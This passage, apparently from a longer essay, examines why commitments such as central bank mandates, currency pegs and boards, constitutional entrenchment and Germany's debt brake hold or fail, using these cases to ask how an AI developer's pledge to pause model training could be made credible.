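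Successful central banks also tend to have one main goal that anyone can measure. New Zealand's 1989 law required the finance minister and the governor to publish an inflation target, and the minister could dismiss a governor who performed badly against it. Many countries copied the target, and their inflation fell. But Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared twenty rich countries and found that those adopting targets had mostly started with higher inflation. Inflation fell in high-inflation countries with or without a target, and once Ball and Sheridan allowed for this, targets made no clear difference.

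British bond prices suggest that a target works better when an independent body pursues it. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, but the finance minister set interest rates until 1997, when the government gave that power to the Bank of England. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson used bond prices to estimate the inflation investors expected many years ahead. Before 1997 these expectations moved with economic news, as if investors doubted the target, but afterwards they hardly moved.

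This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, but it comes from a single reform. The new law also set up a committee to decide interest rates and required it to publish minutes, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

A central bank also announces its interest rate publicly, so banks and borrowers can see the same day whether it has acted. No study described here isolates the effect of this visibility, so the case for it rests on theory. Visibility makes a breach easier to prove. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep training a model inside the company without outsiders noticing. To make its actions similarly visible, the developer would have to let someone else see how much computing power it was using and for what.

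Posen's evidence for the last feature, a constituency that punishes interference, is again a correlation, but a case from American history fits it. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, then created a second bank five years later after severe financial instability. President Andrew Jackson vetoed that bank's renewal in 1832, attacking it as a servant of the rich, and easily won re-election. The bank had powerful supporters, but they could not punish him for destroying it.

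Lenders and savers lose money as soon as inflation rises, so they have a reason to defend a central bank early. The people an AI pause would protect may have lost nothing yet when a company overrides it, while the customers and investors waiting for the model know exactly what they are losing.

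## Case histories: currency pegs and currency boards

If a government doubts that even an independent central banker can keep inflation low, it can instead tie its currency to another country's. A currency peg is a promise to keep an exchange rate fixed, such as one peso to one US dollar. Under a dollar peg, domestic inflation tends to settle near US inflation, and anyone can check the exchange rate to see whether the government is keeping its promise. Arvai and Duque Gabriel (2024) studied 170 economies between 1950 and 2019 and found that pegs lowered inflation persistently, with larger benefits for countries whose policies were less credible.

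Keeping a peg becomes painful in a recession, when a cheaper currency would help exporters and lower interest rates would help borrowers. Governments have broken many pegs for this reason.

### How a currency board works

Under an ordinary peg, the central bank has to buy its own currency from anyone who wants to sell at the fixed price. It pays out of its dollar reserves, and it can raise interest rates to persuade people to keep the currency. The peg ends when the reserves run low or the government decides that the high interest rates are doing too much harm. The government then either devalues, which means lowering the fixed price, or lets the market set the price.

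A currency board adds to a peg a law that foreign reserves must back domestic money. The board issues a new peso only when somebody brings in a dollar, so nobody can print money to pay the government's bills. It withdraws a peso whenever somebody takes a dollar out. If people lose confidence and swap pesos for dollars, pesos become scarce and interest rates rise without anyone deciding to raise them, which tends to draw dollars back.

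A currency board that holds a dollar for every peso it issues backs only cash and the money that commercial banks keep at the central bank. Customers' bank deposits are much larger and have no such backing, so banks can run out of money while the board has all the dollars it needs. Many economists nevertheless thought currency boards nearly unbreakable, because the board could redeem every peso it issued and politicians would have to repeal a law in public to escape it. People who trusted the rate also borrowed in dollars, so a devaluation would ruin many of them, which should deter a government from trying it.

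### Argentina, 1991 to 2002

In February 1991 prices in Argentina were rising by 27% a month, and several attempts to stop inflation had already failed. *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), by the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes what followed. In March Argentina's Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which fixed the exchange rate at 10,000 australes to the dollar. A new peso replaced the austral in January 1992, at one to the dollar. The law also required foreign reserves to back the money supply and banned peso contracts whose payments rose automatically with prices.

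Monthly inflation fell to 2.8% by May 1991, and annual inflation fell to single digits in 1993. The economy grew by an average of nearly 6% a year from 1991 to 1998. In 1995 a financial crisis in Mexico frightened investors away from Argentina too, and Argentine output fell by 2.8%. The government adopted budget measures and economic reforms with the IMF's financial support, and the peg survived. Growth returned the next year, and many observers concluded the peg could survive anything. In October 1998 the head of the IMF called Argentina's recent experience "exemplary".

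Trust in the peg encouraged Argentines and their government, who earned pesos, to borrow in dollars, often at lower interest rates than in pesos. A shopkeeper with a $10,000 loan owed 10,000 pesos while the peg held. At the end of 2002, when the rate was 3.4 pesos to the dollar, the same loan would have come to 34,000 pesos.

Argentina's trouble started in the second half of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debts and investors pulled back from poorer countries. Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued in early 1999, and the peso was rising with the dollar against the euro. Argentine goods became too expensive abroad. A country with a floating currency would have let it fall, but Argentina could become cheaper only if its wages and prices fell, and they fell very slowly. Output shrank by 3.4% in 1999, 0.8% in 2000 and 4.4% in 2001. Public debt rose from 38% of a year's output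 at the end of 1997 to 62% at the end of 2001.

Leaving Argentina's peg early was politically difficult because voters credited it with ending hyperinflation. In the 1999 presidential election, even the main opposition party promised to keep it. IMF staff began to study ways out after Brazil's devaluation but did not raise them with the government, partly because a leak could have set off a rush to sell pesos. The government later refused to discuss alternatives, and the IMF did not insist. During 2001 the IMF raised its promised loans to $22 billion without a plan for what to do if they failed.

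The government also began to adjust the rule in 2001. It announced that it would eventually tie the peso to an average of the dollar and the euro. Until then, it paid exporters a subsidy and charged importers a duty to mimic the effect of a cheaper peso. Investors took these measures as signs of desperation.

Savers pulled their money out of Argentina's banks, and the country's foreign reserves fell from $25 billion to less than $15 billion within the year. In December 2001 the government froze part of people's deposits and restricted transfers abroad. The IMF withheld its next payment, the president resigned amid unrest, and Argentina stopped paying part of its debt. In early January 2002 the government abandoned the peg.

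Output fell by a further 11% in 2002, which brought the total decline since 1998 to nearly 20%. More than a fifth of the workforce was unemployed.

The economists Hanke and Schuler reply that Argentina never had a true currency board. The central bank could count some of its own government's dollar bonds as backing, and it kept powers that an orthodox board would not have. They had warned about this mixture in 1991. Their criticism is fair, but a stricter board would not have made Argentine wages fall faster or reduced dollar debts.

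### What the cost of leaving did

The board rested on an ordinary law, which Congress could repeal. The strong deterrent to leaving was economic, and it grew as people signed more contracts in dollars. It probably helped the peg survive 1995 and may well have delayed the exit after 1999. It did not prevent the exit, and by then more debts could go bad and less money was available to soften the damage.

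Argentina's government avoided some of the penalty by rewriting contracts. In early 2002 it converted dollar bank loans into pesos at one peso per dollar, and dollar deposits at 1.4 pesos per dollar. Borrowers escaped most of the loss, which fell on banks and savers instead. A penalty written into private contracts is weaker than it looks if the party it is meant to restrain can change contract law.

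Neut and Velasco (2003), in *Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?*, explain how a harsher penalty for breaking a promise can make the promise less credible. Most models assume that a government breaks its promise because it wants to. Neut and Velasco also consider a government that is forced to break its promise because it has run out of money, and they assume that it must pay the penalty from the same treasury.

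Suppose a government has raised taxes as far as it can and is still short by 10 billion pesos. It owes 50 billion in pesos, so it can close the gap with a devaluation that wipes out a fifth of the real value of that debt. If leaving the peg also costs the government 15 billion, the gap grows to 25 billion and it has to wipe out half. If it had borrowed more in dollars and owed only 25 billion in pesos, it would have to wipe out all of its peso debt. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they demand higher interest from the start, which makes the crisis more likely.

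The argument depends on a real chance that the government will be unable to pay. If that chance is negligible, a stiffer penalty makes the promise more believable, as usual. A large fine for ending an AI pause early would raise the same problem if the developer might run out of money during the pause. A developer that ran out would have to resume anyway, and the fine would increase its need for quick revenue from its new model.

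Other countries' exits loosely fit the Argentine pattern. Aizenman and Glick (2005), in *Pegged Exchange Rate Regimes*, looked at 63 cases between 1980 and 2001 in which countries moved from a peg or a tightly managed rate to a more flexible one. The longer the old arrangement had lasted, the worse the economy did around the exit, especially in the 32 cases where the currency then fell freely. They call the peg a possible "trap" because it brings trust at first and ends only when a shock is bad enough to break it. But if only severe shocks break firm pegs, the shock itself causes part of the damage after a long peg, so the correlation can't prove that the peg caused all of it.

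Aizenman and Glick still think that a firm peg can be worth adopting, since the early gains may outweigh a later disaster. Argentina had several years of growth and a decade without high inflation.

### Britain in 1992 and self-fulfilling attacks

Britain joined the European exchange rate mechanism in October 1990. Members kept their currencies within agreed bands, and in practice the German mark was the anchor. Britain had to keep the pound above about 2.78 marks. Germany was holding its interest rates high to contain inflation after reunification, so Britain had to keep its own rates high to support the pound, even though Britain was in recession. Many British mortgages had variable rates, so households felt every increase within weeks.

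Speculators could bet against the pound at little risk. Someone who borrowed £1 billion and sold it at the floor received 2.78 billion marks. If the pound then fell to 2.50 marks, the speculator could buy back £1 billion for 2.5 billion marks, repay the loan, and keep marks worth about £110 million, minus interest. If the pound held, the speculator lost little more than the interest. On 16 September 1992 the Bank of England spent billions buying pounds. The government raised its main interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced 15% for the next day, but the selling continued, and Britain left the Exchange Rate Mechanism that evening.

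Whether such an attack succeeds depends on how much the defence hurts. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, argued that a government's discomfort under attack shapes what speculators have reason to do, and described a model in which high unemployment can bring on a crisis. The version below simplifies the one Aizenman and Glick built on Obstfeld's work. A government's loss is

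L = π² + (2 + πᵉ + u − π)², plus C if it leaves the peg.

π is the devaluation, πᵉ is the devaluation people expect, u is the depth of the recession and C is the cost of leaving the peg. The 2 is the extra output the government would like even in a normal year. Expected devaluation does harm because workers ask for higher wages and lenders ask for higher interest.

With C = 8 and a mild recession (u = 1), whether the government holds the peg depends on what people expect. If nobody expects a devaluation, holding means a loss of 9 and the best available devaluation means a loss of 12.5, so the government holds. If everyone expects a devaluation of 3%, holding means a loss of 36 and devaluing means a loss of 26, so the government devalues by the 3% that people expected.

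Raising the cost of leaving makes the peg safer against small recessions:

| Cost of leaving | Peg holds even if people doubt it | Peg holds only if people trust it | Peg fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No recession | Recession up to 2 | Recession above 2 |
| 32 | Recession up to 2 | Recession from 2 to 6 | Recession above 6 |

With the higher exit cost, the government can keep the peg through a recession of 4 as long as people trust it. But in a recession of 7, it abandons the peg at either cost, and incurs 32 instead of 8. Argentina had something like the higher cost, then went into a recession too deep for that cost to keep it on the peg.

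Britain had less to lose from abandoning its peg, because its borrowers mostly owed pounds and the devaluation did not increase their debts. The government cut interest rates to 6% by January 1993, the economy recovered and inflation stayed low. The Conservative government lost its reputation for managing the economy and never fully regained it, but breaking the promise was probably better for the country as a whole than keeping it would have been.

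### When keeping a promise makes it less believable

Defending a currency peg through a painful year is usually thought to build trust by proving that the government is tough. *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Masson and Drazen, 1994) adds that it also leaves the economy weaker. In the paper's model, a policymaker holds the exchange rate in good times and devalues if unemployment gets too high. If unemployment tends to persist, defending the peg this year can make a devaluation next year more likely.

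Suppose a government will give up its peg once unemployment passes 12%. Unemployment is 9%, and defending the peg raises it to 11%. An ordinary shock that adds two points next year will now push unemployment to 13% and end the peg, whereas without the first defence it would have reached only 11%. Observers are reassured to learn that the government will tolerate 11%, but they can also see that it has less room left. Which effect matters more depends on how uncertain they were about the government's toughness and how slowly unemployment falls.

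Masson and Drazen used French and German interest rates to test whether a tough policy can lower confidence in later periods. France had tied its franc to the mark, so lenders who feared a devaluation asked for more interest on francs. The gap between the two countries' rates supported the prediction. One pair of countries is limited evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Jeanne, in *The Persistence of Unemployment Under a Fixed Exchange Rate Peg*, adds that unemployment makes people expect a devaluation, and that this expectation raises interest rates, which increases unemployment further.

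### The Swiss floor

During the euro crisis, investors looking for safety bought so many francs that Swiss exporters suffered. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited foreign currency to prevent it. Unlike Britain, which could run out of marks, Switzerland could always create the francs it needed for these purchases.

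The Swiss National Bank kept the promise for more than three years. By the end of 2014 it held foreign currency worth about three quarters of Switzerland's annual output, and it would lose heavily if the euro fell. The European Central Bank was about to create a large amount of new money, which would probably have forced the Swiss bank to buy much more foreign currency. On 12 January 2015 the Swiss bank's vice-chairman called the floor the cornerstone of its policy. Three days later the bank dropped it without warning, and by the evening a euro bought roughly one franc.

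The bank was rich, independent and technically able to continue indefinitely. It stopped because the expected cost of continuing kept rising and no law required it to continue. The three-member governing board that had made the promise could cancel it at a meeting. A well-funded AI developer that pauses under its own policy is in much the same position.

The bank could hardly have given notice that it would end the floor. Investors would have bought francs at once to profit from the expected rise, and the bank would have had to sell francs to maintain the floor until then. An AI developer doesn't have this reason to end a pause without notice, because nobody can force it to resume early by trading on the announcement.

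### Boards that survived

Hong Kong has kept its dollar close to 7.80 to the US dollar since October 1983. The peg's hardest test followed the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Hong Kong kept the peg when overnight interest rates briefly reached 280% that October, and through the slump that followed, in which consumer prices fell for more than five years, house prices dropped by over half, and unemployment passed 8% in 2003.

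Hong Kong had far more foreign reserves than the rule required, its government owed almost nothing, and its wages could fall. To preserve the rule, the government also departed from the passive role that a currency board is supposed to play. In August 1998 speculators were betting that interest rates would rise and that share prices would fall as a result. The government spent about US$15 billion buying shares to make the bet on share prices unprofitable.

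Estonia set up a currency board in 1992, soon after independence from the Soviet Union, and Bulgaria set one up in 1997 after hyperinflation. In 2009 Estonia's output fell by about 14%. Many Estonians had borrowed in euros, so a devaluation would have hurt them much as it hurt Argentines. Instead of devaluing, the government cut public wages and spending, and in January 2011 the country adopted the euro at the exchange rate it had promised all along. Bulgaria also adopted the euro at its promised rate in January 2026.

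A currency board can therefore survive foreign debts. Estonia's government had borrowed very little, while Argentina's had borrowed more every year. Bulgaria's public debt fell from about a year's output in 1997 to less than a fifth of a year's output by 2008. Estonia and Bulgaria were also working toward joining the euro, which put a limit on how long the sacrifice would last. Estonians in 2009 could expect to adopt it within a couple of years if they kept their peg, whereas Argentines in 2001 were defending a rate with no planned end. Three surviving boards are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and few other promisers have a reward like euro membership.

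### How long pegs last

Famous cases give little idea of how an ordinary peg fares. Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, counted 398 pegs in 125 countries between 1973 and 2004. They treated a currency as pegged if it stayed within 2% of a fixed rate for a whole calendar year, regardless of what its government said. If a government devalued and then fixed a new rate, they counted this as a new peg.

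Half of the pegs lasted two years or less, and the average was 4.67 years. About 44% ended after their first year, and 30% reached five years. Pegs were more likely to survive another year the longer they had lasted. Of those that reached a second year, 71% reached a third, and a peg that had lasted three years had a more than 85% chance of lasting a fourth.

Part of this improvement may reflect sorting. Weak pegs break early, so the older ones are mostly those that were strong from the start, and keeping a promise for years need not make it stronger. Long-lived pegs can also break. Klein and Shambaugh list 36 pegs that had lasted at least five years by 2000, including Hong Kong's and Argentina's, and Argentina's broke about a year later.

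Klein and Marion (1994) studied sixteen Latin American countries and Jamaica in an earlier paper, *Explaining the Duration of Exchange-Rate Pegs*. They found that a currency's inflation-adjusted value helped predict devaluations, as did a change of government, whether regular or not. New leaders can blame the old promise on their predecessors, and a new chief executive at an AI company could do the same.

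Many governments that abandoned a peg soon adopted another. Only 48% of the floating spells in Klein and Shambaugh's data lasted three years. The new peg was usually set at a different exchange rate, so people who had trusted the first promise still lost money.

### The gold standard's escape clause

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its money for a fixed weight of gold. Bordo and Kydland (1990) argue in *The gold standard as a rule* that before 1914 the main countries treated this promise as a rule with an exception. A government could suspend the exchange in a wartime emergency, on the understanding that it would resume at the original price afterward. Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed them at the old price in 1821. The United States suspended payments during the Civil War and resumed them in 1879.

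Returning to gold at the old price kept the wartime exception from undermining the rule. A government that prints money during a war and then fixes a higher gold price has permanently taken wealth from its lenders. If it returns to the old price, lenders who kept its debt are repaid in money worth as much gold as before. Lenders who expect this will keep lending during the war, when the government most needs loans. The exception was also hard to abuse, because everyone could see whether there was a war and few governments would start one merely to escape their debts.

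Returning to the gold standard was painful because prices had to fall. Britain suspended convertibility again during the First World War and restored it at the old gold price in 1925, although British costs had risen too far for that rate. Exporters struggled, unemployment stayed high, and Britain left gold in peacetime in September 1931.

Bordo and Kydland find that England followed the gold standard rule most closely and the United States somewhat less so, while other countries often treated it as a desirable goal. *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* cites surveys in which 21 countries broke the promise on 38 occasions. The escape clause worked best for countries that people already expected to return to gold, and people expected this mainly of countries that had returned before.

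A pause promise with the same kind of exception would name a public event outside the developer's control, such as a war or a government order, and commit the developer to return to the original danger threshold afterwards. A rival's release of a new model would be a poor choice of event, because in a close race this happens every few months and the exception would almost always apply.

### A pause that costs more each month

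An AI pause resembles a peg in a long recession. The developer may lose little in the first weeks, because it can use the time for repairs and testing. Later, customers move to newer models and researchers leave for companies where they can train them. Masson and Drazen's argument then applies. A developer that has paused for six months has shown some resolve, but it may also have less money and be in a weaker position to endure a seventh. The lost months are a reason to end the pause only because they have weakened the company.

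Outsiders who want to know whether a pause will last should therefore look at the developer's finances as well as its record. A company could set aside enough money to pay its staff and suppliers through a pause of a stated length, much as Hong Kong kept more reserves than it needed. It could also say what would end the pause, so that employees and investors had an end in sight, as Estonians did.

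A pause has one large advantage over a peg, which is that investors can't profit from betting against it in a way that helps to break it. A speculator who sells pounds uses up the reserves that defend the pound. Selling a paused developer's shares or buying a rival's takes away nothing the developer needs to keep its computers idle, unless it has to raise money at that moment. A pause is therefore unlikely to collapse in a day the way Britain's peg did.

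When people doubt a currency peg, they sell the currency and make the peg harder to keep. Customers who doubt that an AI pause will last, by contrast, have a reason to wait for the developer's next model instead of switching to a competitor, so the developer loses less business during the pause. A developer may lose customers faster if everyone believes its pause will be long.

Rivals are the exception. If two developers have each promised to pause only while the other does, either may resume because it expects its rival to, and the rival will then follow. The pause could end even if both companies wanted it to continue, much as the government in Obstfeld's model abandons a peg it would have kept if people had trusted it.

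## Case histories: constitutions and constitutional debt limits

Argentina's currency board rested on an ordinary law, which Congress could repeal by an ordinary vote. A government can make a promise harder to undo by entrenching it, usually in the constitution, so that changing it takes more votes, more time or the consent of more people.

### The tools of entrenchment

The most common tool is a supermajority requirement. In a parliament of 100 members, a two-thirds rule lets 34 members block a change that the other 66 want. The rule protects a promise only while about a third of the members still support it.

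A second tool is delay. In Norway, members of parliament can propose a constitutional amendment after one election but vote on it only after the next, as The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) explains. By then voters have had a chance to replace them, and whatever prompted the proposal may be over.

A constitution can also require several bodies to agree, which helps most when they want different things. Many constitutions contain clauses that nobody may amend, such as Germany's protections of human dignity and democracy. But people who cannot amend a constitution can still replace it. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment until 1838 (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*), but the country adopted a new constitution in 1831.

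| Text | Who must agree to an amendment | Built-in delay |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three quarters of the states | None |
| Germany | Two-thirds of both chambers | None |
| Brazil | Three-fifths of both houses, voting twice | Time between the two votes |
| Norway | Two-thirds of parliament | A general election |
| Ordinary company policy | A majority of the board | None |

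### England after 1688

Before 1688, English kings borrowed on terms they could later change. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. He paid the first year's interest but then refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it. The Crown later cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. Kings also dismissed judges who ruled against them.

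In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took much of the Crown's power over money. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that this made the government's promises to lenders credible. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 a group of lenders became the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts and could hold back new money if the government stopped paying old debts.

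Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest rates on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% at the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. Heavier borrowing normally pushes rates up, so North and Weingast infer that lenders thought the government had become much safer.

North and Weingast also explain why William kept to the bargain. Parliament had removed two kings in forty years and could plausibly remove another. In return for its new powers, it voted enough taxes to pay for his war with France, so he had less need to cheat. They doubt that concern for his reputation would have been enough. A king who may lose his throne in a war cares little what lenders will think of him in ten years, like the impatient government in Barro and Gordon's model.

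Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and that they rose and fell with Dutch rates. Britain also paid rates at least as high as European countries that protected property less well. Much of the fall from 14% to 3% may therefore have had little to do with Parliament. The growth in the amount people lent is harder to explain without Parliament, although the new taxes would have let Britain afford a larger debt even if lenders had no special faith in the constitution.

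Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, asks why Parliament itself did not default. Most members were landowners, who paid a land tax that went towards the debt and could have gained from a default. Financiers made up only 10% to 15% of the House of Commons. But the financiers belonged to the Whig party, along with many landowners who agreed with them about religion and foreign policy, and the Whigs voted together to repay.

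When the Tories took power in 1710, the price of Bank of England stock fell by 20% in about four months, and the government had to pay higher interest on new loans. War does not easily explain the change, because England had been fighting since 1702. Rates fell again once the Whigs returned to power in 1715, though peace helped too. Stasavage estimates that full Whig control of Parliament lowered rates by about two percentage points compared with full Tory control, but he had few loans to work with.

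Requiring several bodies to agree is therefore not enough if none of them represents the people whom a broken promise would hurt. In France in 1715, some supporters of limits on royal power wanted them in order to repudiate the king's debts. But English lenders could manage with only one friendly chamber, because both had to consent to any change in the Bank's legal privileges. From 1701 to 1708 the Whigs controlled only the House of Lords, and rates stayed fairly low. Likewise, a second body with a veto over changes to an AI developer's pause promise would help only if its members cared about the danger more than the board did.

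### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. The constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Half ended within 18 years, about 7% ended within two, and only 19% lasted fifty. Constitutions thus last several times longer than currency pegs, half of which ended within two years, but not nearly as long as their drafters usually intend.

Coups, defeat in war and changes of leader made a constitution more likely to end. Constitutions lasted longer in democracies where the public had ratified them, in a referendum or through an elected convention. Courts with the power to interpret a constitution also made it last longer.

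Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects on how long constitutions last. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. A president who can amend a constitution has less reason to replace it. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton credit flexibility for the Norwegian constitution's survival. It turned 200 in 2014.

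A constitution can survive while a promise inside it does not, so data on how long constitutions last are not necessarily an argument against entrenchment. Many Latin American constitutions limit how long a president may serve. Getúlio Vargas of Brazil was due to leave office in 1938, so in 1937 he declared the constitution void and wrote another. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their limits relaxed by amendment. Their constitutions count as survivors in the data, although voters who had relied on the old limit lost it just as Brazilians had in 1937. Mexico has kept both its 1917 constitution and its one-term limit.

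Constitutions that are easy to amend can still restrain politicians if they are specific. Versteeg and Zackin note that many countries and American states have long, detailed constitutions that they amend often, and argue that this is an alternative way to control those in power. The public keeps giving new, precise instructions instead of permanently protecting a few broad principles. This works for a company's policy only if someone other than the company writes the instructions.

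### The German debt brake

Germany amended its constitution in 2009 to limit government borrowing. Under the "debt brake", the federal government could run a deficit, adjusted for booms and recessions, of at most 0.35% of GDP a year. In 2024 the limit was about €15 billion. From 2020 the sixteen federal states could not run such deficits at all.

The debt brake had an escape clause. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, could suspend the limit in a natural disaster or another emergency beyond the state's control, if they also adopted a plan to repay the extra debt. They suspended it for each year from 2020 to 2023, because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

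The Federal Constitutional Court kept the clause from becoming a general permission to borrow. In November 2023 it ruled that the government's attempt to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund was unconstitutional. The coalition then struggled to agree on a budget, and it collapsed a year later after the finance minister refused to suspend the debt brake again to help pay for aid to Ukraine. Few of the promises in earlier sections had such a strong enforcer, since ministers could neither overrule the judges nor dismiss them.

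Friedrich Merz's centre-right alliance won Germany's February 2025 election after a campaign in which he attacked parties that wanted more debt-financed investment. On 4 March he and the Social Democrats announced that they would change the constitution to allow much more borrowing. He cited Russia's "war of aggression against Europe", and Fortune (2025) adds that President Trump's approaches to Russia had made Europeans doubt American support for NATO. Thomas Silberhorn, a member of parliament from Merz's alliance, told DW (2025) that his party had changed its position because of the threat to Germany. Eunews reported that Alice Weidel of the far-right AfD called the reversal the worst deception of voters in the country's history.

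The amendment exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP from the limit, without setting a new ceiling. It also created a twelve-year, €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection. Euromaidan Press' *German Parliament unlocks billions for defense, infrastructure, and Ukraine in historic vote* (2025) puts the states' share of the fund at €100 billion. The states together could now also borrow 0.35% of GDP a year. Spread evenly, the fund alone allows about €42 billion of borrowing a year, nearly three times the old federal limit.

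Merz held the vote in the outgoing Bundestag on 18 March, a week before the newly elected members took their seats. His alliance and the Social Democrats needed the Greens for a two-thirds majority and changed the bill substantially to get their support, according to Noerr's *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025). The bill passed by 513 votes to 207, according to the official count reported by The Wire. That was 24 more votes than it needed, and in the new Bundestag the same parties would have been seven short. Opponents failed to get the Constitutional Court to stop the special session (Oppenhoff, 2025), and the upper house approved the amendment on 21 March.

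A rule that could be changed only by two-thirds of both chambers had thus been amended 17 days after the announcement. A Norwegian-style delay would have held up the amendment until after another election. If Russia was about to become much more dangerous, that delay might have been a serious mistake. But the package also covered roads, railways and climate projects, which had little to do with Russia and which the parties whose votes Merz needed had wanted to borrow for over many years. An AI developer might similarly have a good reason to relax one part of its pause promise and use the occasion to relax others.

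The rest of the debt brake may be harder to change. The AfD and the Left together hold more than a third of the new Bundestag, so they can block any amendment that both oppose. A government commission on further reform could not agree and was going to give the finance minister three separate proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). In July 2026, Merz called the obstacles to another change in this parliament extremely high, according to dpa-AFX's *Merz* (2026).

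### Why the powerful obey a text

Merz worked hard to win a two-thirds majority, although he could in principle have waited to become chancellor and told the finance ministry to borrow without one. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson asked in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) why presidents and parliamentary majorities, who control the army, the police and the budget, obey a constitution they could ignore. The power of the courts doesn't explain this, because judges depend on the same officials to carry out their rulings.

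Part of the answer is coordination. A president who stays past the end of a term will probably sack a lone official who resists, but cannot sack everyone. Each official therefore wants to know whether the others will resist too. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written constitution helps because it defines in advance what counts as a violation. If the limit is one term, everyone can see on the same day that the president has broken it. A president who expects this may never try to stay. A vague limit works less well, since people who might have resisted together can disagree about whether the president has broken it.

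Vested interests also protect a constitution. People build careers, parties and businesses around the existing rules and lose what they have built if the rules change. Shareholders in the Bank of England had such a stake in Parliament's control over debt.

The difficulty of replacing a constitution also deters governments from breaking it. A government that discards one constitutional rule may find that its opponents no longer respect the others, including those that give it power. The country would then have to negotiate new rules, and nobody could be sure of doing better under them. German politicians who dislike the debt brake still rely on the same constitution for their elections and courts.

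Of the three protections, coordination would be the most useful to an AI developer. Employees who hesitate to object alone could more easily act together if the company had published a precise trigger and they could all see that a model had met it. The other two protections are weak for a company's pause promise, because few people's livelihoods depend on it and the company can write a new one without affecting anyone's salary or shares. Customers and insurers could strengthen them somewhat by writing the policy into their own contracts, which the company would then have to renegotiate if it weakened the policy.

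### Waldron's objection

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that the story of Ulysses gives constitutional limits more support than they deserve. Ulysses knew what he wanted and knew that the song would disturb his judgement. Citizens who entrench a right, however, usually disagree about what it requires, and those who later want to change it may have reached a different view through careful thought. Entrenchment then lets one side of a reasonable disagreement keep winning after it has lost the majority. A constitution also differs from the rope that bound Ulysses because it gives the decision to judges, who disagree among themselves and settle the matter by voting.

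Defenders of precommitment, including Stephen Holmes, reply that a majority can govern only because some rules are already fixed, such as who may vote and how to count the votes. This defends election rules well but debt limits less well. A better argument for debt limits is that some of the people who will have to repay the debt are too young to vote or not yet born. The debt brake may bind today's majority, but without it that majority could leave them with debts they had no say in. Elster's point that constitution-makers mostly bind others does not settle whether today's majority or these future taxpayers should prevail.

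Waldron's objection has less force against a binding pause promise. The members of the public whom a dangerous model could harm have no vote on the company's board, so limiting what its directors may do takes no democratic power from anyone. His point about disagreement still applies, though. Directors who think a danger test is faulty may be right, and a rule they could never change would bind them to the judgement of whoever wrote the test.

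### Entrenching a company's promise

Constitutional tools are much weaker in a boardroom. On a board of nine, a simple majority is five votes and a two-thirds majority is six, so a supermajority rule would require only one more vote. That vote is easy to get if the same people chose all nine directors.

Delay is more promising because it works even when every director agrees. The policy could require the board to vote twice, six months apart, before weakening the promise. It could also bar departing directors from voting on such changes, which would prevent a repeat of what happened in the last week of the old Bundestag. If these rules appear only in the policy, though, the board can delete them and weaken the promise at the same meeting. They would be safer in the company's charter. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors normally cannot amend the charter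 without a shareholder vote. But shareholders who expect to profit from the next model would probably consent, as English landowners might have consented to a default if the Whig alliance had not held them back.

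## Case histories: automatic budget cuts and trading halts

Entrenchment makes a promise hard to amend, but someone still has to decide to carry it out. Automatic rules are meant to remove that decision. The US Congress has used such rules against its own budget deficits since 1985, and stock exchanges use them to stop trading when prices fall sharply. Congress has cancelled or shrunk most of its automatic cuts, but American exchanges stopped trading four times in ten days in March 2020, as their rules required.

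### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act

In fiscal year 1985 the US government spent $212 billion more than it raised, or 5.1% of GDP. Most members of Congress wanted a smaller deficit but disagreed about how to get one. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which President Reagan signed on 12 December 1985, postponed that argument. It limited the deficit to $171.9 billion in 1986 and lowered the limit each year until it reached zero in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). If the projected deficit exceeded the limit (in most years, by more than $10 billion), the president had to order a "sequester", a set of across-the-board cuts large enough to close the gap, half from defence and half from other programs.

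Senator Phil Gramm wanted the threat of automatic cuts to force a compromise. He later testified that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester." But the act exempted Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and many other programs, so their supporters had less reason to bargain. Programs without an exemption faced larger cuts, even if Congress had already trimmed them that year.

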